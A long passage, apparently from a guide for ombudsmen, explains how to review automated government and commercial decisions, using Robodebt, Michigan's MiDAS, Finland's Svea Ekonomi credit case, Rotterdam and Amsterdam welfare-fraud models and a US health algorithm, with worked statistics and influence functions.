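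5. Compare the result with the law, or with the organisation's policy where no law applies. This exposes a wrong rule, as with the cancelled unemployment payments in Australia. Discretion may also be missing, if the law tells an official to weigh the circumstances and the software leaves no room for that.
6. Change one item at a time and see whether the result flips. This shows which facts the decision turned on, including any that should have played no part.
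7. Ask what relevant fact the system never received. The records often can't answer this, so the reviewer has to ask the person.

A reviewer who finds one fault should keep checking, because that fault may not explain the decision. Suppose the software refused a claim and had the wrong date of birth. The reviewer should correct the date and run the case again. If the software still refuses the claim, the date wasn't the reason. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record showing one problem can mislead people about where the fault lies. They add that the fault is often outside the model, for example in a wrong assumption about what the system was for.

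In government, the comparison with the law probably deserves the most time. Miller, in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’*, expects mistakes in turning law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in automated public decisions. Miller is the ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales, and this is his judgement as an experienced official, not the result of counting cases. He also points out that such mistakes may not be obvious to anyone they affect. The law he works under lets him criticise conduct based on a mistake of law or fact, or on an irrelevant consideration. Wrong data is a mistake of fact and a wrong rule is usually a mistake of law, so the procedure leads fairly directly to findings an ombudsman can make.

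### Changing one item at a time

Svea Ekonomi refused the Finnish applicant credit, using a score from a crude learned model. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. His case shows how useful this test is and where it can mislead. In an invented version of the scoring, an applicant needs 50 points and the man has 44.

| Item changed | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
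| None | 44 | Refused |
| Woman instead of man | 52 | Accepted |
| Swedish speaker instead of Finnish speaker | 51 | Accepted |
| Town instead of countryside | 49 | Refused |

Living in the countryside lowered the man's score by five points, but changing his address alone doesn't reverse the decision. A reviewer who recorded only "accepted" or "refused" would wrongly conclude that his address made no difference. The reviewer should therefore also record the score, and try some changes in pairs, since two items that don't reverse the decision separately may reverse it together. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* explains that the real ombudsman asked the tribunal to consider gender, age, language and residence both separately and in combination.

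Some changes create a person who couldn't exist. If a reviewer lowers an applicant's age from 45 to 20 but leaves 25 years of employment on the form, the applicant is unlike anyone in a learned model's training data, and the model's output may mean very little. The test also can't detect discrimination through stand-ins. If a model never receives an applicant's gender, the reviewer can't change it, but the model may still penalise a job that mostly women do. Finding that out requires comparing error rates between groups.

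Even a clear flip in the decision can be correct, since doubling an applicant's income ought to turn some refusals into approvals. The reviewer needs a standard for which facts may count, and Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal supplied one in its decision of 21 March 2018. According to FIN-FSA, the tribunal held that a lender may never use gender as a factor in a credit decision. It found the use of native language particularly reprehensible, and thought age might be acceptable mainly for young applicants.

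The tribunal also rejected the use of place of residence. According to AlgorithmWatch, it held that nobody can infer a person's ability to repay from where he lives, even with statistical methods. That is a strong claim, since default rates may well differ between places. The tribunal had a narrower reason that is easier to defend. The company had offered no evidence that living in a certain area indicated anything about an individual resident's ability to repay.

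Svea Ekonomi replied that residence was only one factor in an individual overall assessment, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset. But the assessment was hardly individual, since the score was based on facts the applicant shared with thousands of other people. The company's country manager also argued that no outside body should define a lender's criteria. Lenders do need freedom to decide which risks to take, but Finnish law already prohibited some criteria before the tribunal heard the case.

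Comparing this man's data with its sources would have revealed no error, but the last step of the procedure reveals several omissions. The tribunal said that assessing creditworthiness means looking at the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets. The EDPB reports that when the Data Protection Ombudsman examined the company's refusal of another applicant, he too found that the automated process had not considered the applicant's financial position. This suggests that the fault lay in the company's process and not just in one file.

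The decision doesn't rule out using statistics. FIN-FSA explains that Finnish banks may generally compare a customer with similar borrowers as a supplement, as long as they also assess verified information about the customer's income and other finances, and the comparison doesn't lead to discrimination. The decision also doesn't show that the man would have repaid the loan, since judging that would have required asking him what he earned.

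### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt was a rule-based system. A simplified example with invented numbers shows its main fault. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $150 in that fortnight. Anna earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Then her job ends, and she claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Each time, she correctly reports no earnings and receives the full $500.

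The tax office knows only that Anna's employer paid her $15,600 that year and gave the whole year as her period of employment. The software divides $15,600 by 26, which gives earnings of $600 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefit. That would be $450 over the limit, so each payment should have been $225 lower. The software therefore calculates a debt of 13 × $225 = $2,925, although Anna owes nothing.

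Ben earned $600 in every fortnight of the same year. He claimed the benefit for 13 of those fortnights and reported no earnings, so he does owe $2,925.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $600 |
| Earnings per fortnight while off benefit | $1,200 | $600 |
| Total for the year | $15,600 | $15,600 |
| Debt according to averaging | $2,925 | $2,925 |
| True debt | $0 | $2,925 |

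The yearly total is the same for both, so no calculation based on that total alone could tell them apart.

A reviewer who applied the procedure to Anna's case would find that the total matches her payslips. Running the code again or doing the calculation by hand would also give $2,925, so the code is doing what its designers intended. The reviewer would find the error by checking the law, which reduces the benefit according to what a person earned in each fortnight. If the reviewer changes the dates of employment to the 13 fortnights Anna worked, the debt disappears. But correct dates would not have protected a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year and had busy and quiet months. The underlying fault was in the rule, which calculated debts without data on when people earned their money.

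The government did ask people about the difference before it raised a debt. Its notices asked them to check, confirm or update their employment income, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Royal Commission's account, which Self Employed Australia reprints, states that the government used averaging if someone didn't reply, didn't give details that explained the difference, or agreed with the tax data. Under the last condition, Anna could truthfully agree that she had earned $15,600 and get a false debt as a result.

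Explaining the difference was often hard because the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Someone who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. The government already had what the person had reported each fortnight, but it treated an average as better evidence.

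People with irregular work were the most likely to suffer. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. A student who worked full-time over the summer and claimed a benefit during term would look just like Anna.

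Using this method, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In the same case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaged tax data. It has since referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so the total depends on who is counted.

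The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. In her preface in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". But cancelling all the debts did not show how many people were in Anna's position and how many were in Ben's. The claims were unlawful in both cases because the government had not shown that anyone owed the money, and an ombudsman can reach that finding without calculating anyone's true debt.

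Correcting an older fault in the same benefit system may take longer. When a payslip covered days in more than one benefit fortnight, officials used to spread the earnings evenly over those days, a practice called income apportionment. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) puts the resulting unlawful debts at A$4.31 billion, affecting almost three million people. Here a court approved a revised method, so the government can recalculate each debt and some people may still owe money. The median debt is only A$330, and the debts are 19 years old on average, so few people will still have the payslips. Waiving such small, old debts would probably make more sense than investigating each file.

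### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was a rule-based system that the US state of Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it identified suspected cases and, in many of them, also decided that the person had committed fraud and set a penalty. The agency then stopped letting the software make these findings alone, and a court agreement later made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

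Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

MIRS News Service reports 43,928 reversals in total, or 70% of the cases. The agency began refunding $20.8 million. Michigan also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

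Michigan had also averaged people's wages over each quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports only the total for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that total makes it look as if she earned $500 a week, even in the weeks when she said she had no work, so the software treats her as having hidden her wages.

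In May 2017, the agency was about halfway through reviewing the cases that had involved an investigator. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists its reasons for the first 6,872 reversals. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, staff managed to reach the person and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. The agency also found that 5% of the people had not been overpaid, so they couldn't have committed fraud.

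These percentages show why a reviewer needs the whole procedure. Checking only whether the quarterly total was right would have missed the largest group, and relying only on the file would have missed the people who had something to add.

A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. In the final review, the agency asked whether the person had received too much and, if so, whether they had intended to commit fraud. Most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Software can compare two sums of money, but the comparison can't show whether someone lied or misunderstood. In the averaging cases, the agency also reversed its finding unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate. Some of those people may have hidden wages, but it is reasonable to accept that risk to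 avoid calling someone a fraud without evidence. The 85% is therefore the share of accusations the agency could not support, not the share of people who had done nothing wrong.

The agency was reviewing its own decisions and would usually have an incentive to confirm them, so the high reversal rate is easier to believe, although by 2017 the agency was also under political pressure to put things right. Appeals had exposed only a small part of the problem. They had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of all the findings, and most of the findings that nobody appealed turned out to be wrong. It took until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people the system had falsely accused (University of Michigan, 2024).

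### From one file to many

An ombudsman rarely has the staff to check 40,000 cases, but can estimate how often a system goes wrong from a random sample. The reviewer uses a random number generator to select cases from the complete list of decisions, then applies the procedure to each selected file. The list should include decisions that nobody disputed and those that favoured the person. The reviewer must define a wrong decision before opening the first file. In Michigan, the error rate would have been very different depending on whether the reviewer checked that people had received too much or that they had committed fraud.

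Suppose 30 decisions in a random sample of 300 turn out to be wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but another 300 files would probably give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a margin of error, which for a rate *p* in a sample of *n* cases is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 300, the margin of error is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The reviewer can report that the system gets about 10% of decisions wrong, give or take 3.4 points. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that about 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way will contain the true rate.

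The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of decisions it was drawn from, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a million decisions as for 20,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many files, so the reviewer would have to check 1,200 to get from 3.4 points to 1.7.

If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of *n* decisions, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. As a rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. If the system gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, the chance of drawing *n* correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A clean sample of 300 therefore leaves room for an error rate of about 1%, or 10,000 wrong decisions a year in a system that makes a million. If an organisation checks 30 files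 and announces that it found no errors, the rate could still be around 10%.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer could check every file in the sample. Suppose the organisation has lost the records for 20 of the 300, and the reviewer finds 30 errors in the other 280. If all the decisions in the missing files were right, the error rate in the sample is 10%, and if all of them were wrong, it is almost 17%. The reviewer should report both figures and should not replace the missing files with others, because a department that keeps poor records may also make poor decisions.

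A reviewer may also learn little about a small group from a sample of the whole caseload. If one applicant in fifty needs an interpreter, a sample of 300 will contain about six such applicants. A reviewer who suspects that the system treats them worse should draw a separate random sample from that group.

How the reviewer chooses the files matters more than how many are checked, and Michigan is an example. Before the full review, the state had checked part of the caseload. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the software had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and was wrong in 93% of those the state had checked. The Associated Press (2017) put the number checked at 22,427 and attributed the rate to Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the inquiry. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but the full review found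 an error rate of 85%, so chance can't explain the gap. Either the first batch wasn't typical of the cases in the full review, or the agency judged that batch by a different standard.

Either rate was disastrous, so the difference hardly mattered in practice. The agency had to go through all the cases to correct them, but could have discovered the problem with far less work. If 85% of the software's findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 wrong ones, and the chance of finding fewer than ten was less than one in ten thousand. One investigator could probably have checked those 20 files within a few weeks of the system's launch in 2013.

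## Checking a system against the data it was trained on

Michigan's fraud software followed written rules, so a reviewer could trace each wrong finding to the case file or to a rule. A learned model can also go wrong because its training data left people out or carried misleading labels. Outsiders have examined three learned models closely enough to show how this happens. One picks American patients for extra medical care, and the other two, in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, picked people on welfare for investigation.

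Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they analysed it for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine *WIRED*. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some people only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The trees used 315 inputs in total, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

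### Whom the examples cover

In the simplest check, the reviewer takes each group of people the organisation scores and compares the group's share of the training data with its share of the real caseload.

About 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients were under 27, so a representative set of training examples would have included about 880 of them. Braun and colleagues found 52 in the training data. Age was by far the most important input, and the model gave younger people higher scores. Young people may have broken the rules more often than older recipients, but the city was sending them to fraud investigators with very little evidence about people their age.

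Medicine has similar cases. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* describes the Framingham score for heart disease, which worked well for white people of European descent but less well for other people. In the Netherlands, a newer European score, SCORE2, performs worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin.

Training data that include groups in the same proportions as the population can still contain too few members of a small group, as can a random sample of cases. A reviewer should look at the number of examples from each group as well as the percentage, and the organisation may need to collect extra examples from small groups.

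### Where the labels came from

Rotterdam's training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". Officials had chosen some of them at random and found others through anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as those of all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

The way officials choose whom to investigate can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Braun and colleagues give the example of tips that uncover more fraud than themed investigations do. If most of the women in the data came from tips and most of the men from themed investigations, the model would associate being a woman with fraud, although the difference came from how officials had found people. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken some rule, compared with 21% of those the city had picked at random. A reviewer should ask which examples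 came from random selection, because only those can be used to estimate how common fraud is.

The reviewer also needs to know what the label meant to the people who assigned it. Rotterdam told the reporters that the model looked for a range of infractions, including failure to report a change in living arrangements or income. Someone who forgot a form could therefore get the same label as someone who lied deliberately. Amsterdam labelled past cases as "investigation worthy" or not, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* records that the city admitted the labelling involved subjective judgement. The reviewer can test such labels by giving a few hundred old files to two investigators who can't see the original label or each other's answers. If they often disagree, the model learned partly from individual investigators' opinions.

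A model trained on old cases may not copy the prejudices of the staff who handled them. Amsterdam checked for this before launching its welfare model. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Evidence of biased staff is a good reason to test a model, but a reviewer can't use it to predict which way the model will err.

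### Whether the label measures the right thing

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help from nurses and doctors. The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help, even though race was not one of the software's inputs.

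The cause was the label, because the programme was for people with complex health needs but the makers had trained the software to predict medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less reason to trust doctors. A reviewer who compared the predictions with the recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model.

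Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the label.

| Label | Black patients among the 3% with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

This is strong evidence that the label mattered, because nothing else differed. People often quote a larger effect from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients who would get extra help. That figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health, which no software can predict perfectly, so a better label would probably achieve less.

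The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased* in Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec reports that retraining the software to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

A reviewer can use the same method elsewhere. The reviewer needs a second measure of whatever the decision is supposed to be about, such as diagnoses instead of bills, and then compares people from different groups who have the same score. This may not require all the data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a technique for choosing between cost and illness as labels, using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But somebody must have recorded the second measure. Rotterdam's reporters, for instance, had no independent record of who had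 committed fraud.

### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

Removing ethnicity from a model's inputs doesn't prevent discrimination if other inputs reveal it. Rotterdam's model had about 20 inputs on language, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. To measure the effect of language, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch. They changed nothing else and ran both copies through the model. People were 2.22 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

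This applies the method of changing one item at a time to thousands of files instead of one, and it shows the effect of an input when everything else stays the same. The reporters also compared people using their unaltered records, and the two comparisons sometimes produced very different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child, the figure fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other inputs that tend to go with being a parent, such as the length of a past relationship. A reviewer who changed only one input would have concluded that parents were at little disadvantage.

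Gender showed the opposite pattern. Changing only gender raised women's average score by almost 0.02, but women's real scores were only 0.01 higher than men's, because other inputs pushed men's scores up. A reviewer needs to make both comparisons and also test some combinations of characteristics. Recasting everyone in the data as a migrant mother with money problems made them more than five times as likely to reach the high-risk group as recasting them as a man with the opposite characteristics. Some of these invented profiles could hardly exist, so the exact multiple deserves less weight than the direction of the difference.

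Amsterdam tried to avoid the problem by using only 15 inputs and leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The first version of its system was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

An organisation may defend a suspicious input by saying that it makes the model more accurate. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) explain why this is a weak defence when the label is only a rough substitute for the real outcome. Suppose two men have each been arrested twice, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. People there get arrested after fewer offences, so he has probably committed fewer crimes than the other man. But he is also more likely to be arrested again. If a model trained to predict arrests uses neighbourhood as an input, it will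 therefore give him the higher risk score. The input makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result for simple models. If an input rises with the label but falls with the real outcome among people who are otherwise alike, leaving it out improves predictions of the real outcome. This is hard to apply because nobody has a complete record of crime. Their study of 25,918 felony cases used real arrest records but had to simulate the offences. A reviewer will usually have to make a similar assumption about what was not recorded, and should state it.

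### When new cases differ from the old ones

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A cut-off score that suits the training data may therefore flag far too many people in practice.

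The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked its flags without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants without Dutch nationality. The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it made people with a Western nationality count for more and the rest count for less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In the next test most of the gap disappeared.

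The improvement didn't last. In a live pilot in 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications and was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It sent more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The responsible official stopped the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

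Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. That explanation is plausible, and the cut-off would be easy to fix. It has no firm explanation for why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed, and with only 1,600 applications, some of the difference between groups may have been chance. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, saw the episode as support for his view that nobody can engineer fairness into such a system, but one short pilot is weak evidence for such a general claim. The project's manager wanted another year of tests, but stopping was reasonable because the model had also failed at its main task.

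A system that passes a bias test on last year's applications may therefore fail on this year's. A reviewer should compare recent cases with the training data and repeat the test on the recent ones. The reviewer should also test each version of the system separately. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only about 70% of the inputs stayed the same between the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions.

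### Comparing mistakes between groups

A model may be too inaccurate to justify using it on anyone. Rotterdam evaluated its model and found it only 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. If that means 50% more investigations would find something, the model would have raised the success rate from about 21% to 32%, and two out of three people it selected would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

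If the model does work, the next step is to see whom its mistakes harm. Suppose it scores 1,000 claimants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south. Investigators then check all 2,000, including those the model didn't flag, and find 100 wrongful claims in each group.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest people flagged | 90 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
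| False alarm rate | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 270 ÷ 900 = 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 80 ÷ 350 = 23% |

The model catches 80% of wrongful claims in both districts, but an honest person in the south is three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in the north. A city that published only the 80% figure would appear to treat the two districts equally.

Heavier investigation of the south in the past could have caused this. Suppose 10% of claims in each district were wrongful, and officials checked 200 of 1,000 claimants in the north and 600 of 1,000 in the south, all chosen at random. They would have found 20 wrongful claims in the north and 60 in the south. If everyone else is recorded as honest in the training data, fraud appears in 2% of northern examples and 6% of southern ones. The model would then treat living in the south as a sign of fraud, although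 people there were no more dishonest.

On its own, this would raise all southerners' scores, so the model should also catch more than 80 of the wrongful claims there. It doesn't, so it must also be worse at telling honest southerners from dishonest ones. Heavier investigation could explain that too, because officials who went through southerners' papers more thoroughly may have recorded harmless mistakes as fraud. The model would then flag southerners who make such mistakes.

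The explanation depends on how the city built the data. If the data included only people officials had investigated, the fraud rate would be 10% in both districts (20 of 200 and 60 of 600), and extra random checks would not distort those rates. The fault would then have to lie in how officials chose people or in what they recorded.

To confirm the explanation, a reviewer would need three kinds of evidence:

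- the number of past investigations in each district, and how officials chose whom to investigate
- a fresh look at a random sample of old files from both districts, by investigators who apply one standard and can't see where the person lives
- the results of a new model, trained on corrected labels and tested on the same 2,000 people.

If the false alarm rate in the south fell to nearly 10% with corrected labels, the old labels very probably caused the problem. If it stayed near 30%, the reviewer should look for another cause, such as missing information about southern claimants.

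In this example, southerners do worse on both the false alarm rate and the share of correct flags. In Amsterdam, the group that did worse on one measure did better on the other. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
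| False alarm rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those without Dutch nationality were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both are possible because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications had real problems. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the test deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

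In the northern district, which had 100 wrongful claims, 90 of the 170 flags, or 53%, were wrong. If the district had 200 wrongful claims instead, and the model still caught 80% of them and had the same 10% false alarm rate, it would flag 160 wrongful claims and 80 honest people, so only 33% of its flags would be wrong. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in concluding that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. But if the groups differ in this way and the model makes mistakes, it can't close all the gaps.

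Someone therefore has to choose a measure. Amsterdam tried to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group. This spreads the burden across groups, but honest people in one group can still face a higher risk than those in another. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group in this test, the false alarm rate would have been about 37% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 28% for the others. The false alarm rate is probably the best measure for a complaint about a false accusation, because it gives an innocent person's risk of being flagged. The ombudsman should publish the other measures too, since an organisation that can choose its own measure will be tempted to pick the most flattering.

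All these rates depend on the labels in the test data. If investigators wrongly recorded honest people as fraudsters, the model's false alarms against them will count as successes. A sample of people whom investigators have checked properly, whatever score the model gave them, is therefore more useful than a large file of old outcomes.

### What outsiders learned from the data

Lighthouse Reports and its partners sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over its model, after a year of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. It had accidentally left the real records, without names, in the code behind the charts, and the reporters found them there. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023)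 points out that the public had to wait six years from the model's launch for a full account of it.

| System | What outsiders had | What they could establish | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | The model and the training data, without labels | Gaps in coverage, and how each input changed real people's scores | Whether the model was wrong more often about some groups |
| Amsterdam | The model, and totals that the city calculated | Error rates for each group | Whether individual records and labels were sound |
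| US health care | Scores, inputs, costs and medical records from one hospital | That cost was a poor measure of need | Whether the maker's national training data had other faults |

With the model alone, the Rotterdam reporters could have tested it on invented people, but they would not have discovered that the training data included only 52 people under 27. The labels were missing from the data, so nobody outside the city could tell whether women's higher scores reflected more fraud, past suspicion of women or a bad model. An ombudsman with legal access to datasets should ask for the labels and for a record of how each person came to be in the data.

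Rotterdam could have learned much of this itself. Its code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups more than others, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of the data could bias the results, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. It later agreed with the reporters' overall findings and acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable substitute for migrant background.

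In Amsterdam, the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, prefer that auditors verify an organisation's tests instead of running their own, partly because auditors may find it hard to judge their own work impartially. That is sensible for routine checks, but when an ombudsman suspects that the organisation has made a mistake, someone from the ombudsman's office should at least watch the tests run and check a sample of the records behind the totals.

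### Tracing one result to training examples

A person who has received a bad result may ask which past cases led to it. The most direct method is to remove an example from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the result changes. This is practical for a small model. If Amsterdam's model took a minute to train, retraining it without each of its 3,400 examples in turn would take about 57 hours. The reviewer should also retrain a few times on the full data to see how much the score varies by chance.

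Nobody can do this for every document behind a large language model, which may take weeks to train once. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, most often with an influence function:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

- *L* is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer for one case.
- *Test* is the case in question, and *example* is the training example whose effect the reviewer wants to know.
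- ∇ (the gradient) is a list with one entry for each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each entry gives how quickly the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly.
- ᵀ turns the first list on its side so that the two sides of the formula multiply into a single number.
- *H* (the Hessian) is a table that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the example's pull on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would actually shift.

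The result estimates how the loss on the test case would change if the example counted slightly more in training. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A negative result means the example helped the model with this case. The reviewer estimates the effect of removing the example by reversing the result's sign and dividing by the number of training examples.

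A very simple model, for example, predicts the same number for everyone, the average of 100 past amounts. The average is 50, one of the amounts is 149, and the right answer for the test case is 60. The loss is half the squared error, so it is ½ × 10² = 50. The gradients are 50 − 60 = −10 for the test case and 50 − 149 = −99 for the amount of 149, and *H* is 1. The influence of that amount is −(−10 × −99) = −990. Dividing by the 100 amounts, removing it should raise the loss by about 9.9. The average would actually fall to 49 and the loss would rise by 10.5, to 60.5, so the estimate is close, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

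The right answer in a disputed decision may be unknown, so a reviewer can replace the test loss with the model's score and estimate how the training example affected that score. But the formula needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, so it doesn't apply directly to decision trees like Rotterdam's. Retraining is the better option for those anyway.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the point of lowest loss, which is rarely true of large neural networks. For a large language model, *H* is far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *Under the Influence*. They trained one language model on the full data and another without any of the sentences that had a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about two places. Comparing the two let them check that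 a model had learned the feature from those sentences. They then checked whether the three methods ranked those sentences as influential.

The sentences that the methods picked out were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the feature itself, and the results varied with the method and the type of feature. The models were small and old-fashioned, with at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, so the methods may behave differently on current systems, but evidence from larger models isn't reassuring. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who found that, in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another comparison they cite, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding passages that stated a fact. The influence method may still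 have been right, because a model can pick up a fact from text that never states it, but this result makes the method's output hard to use as evidence.

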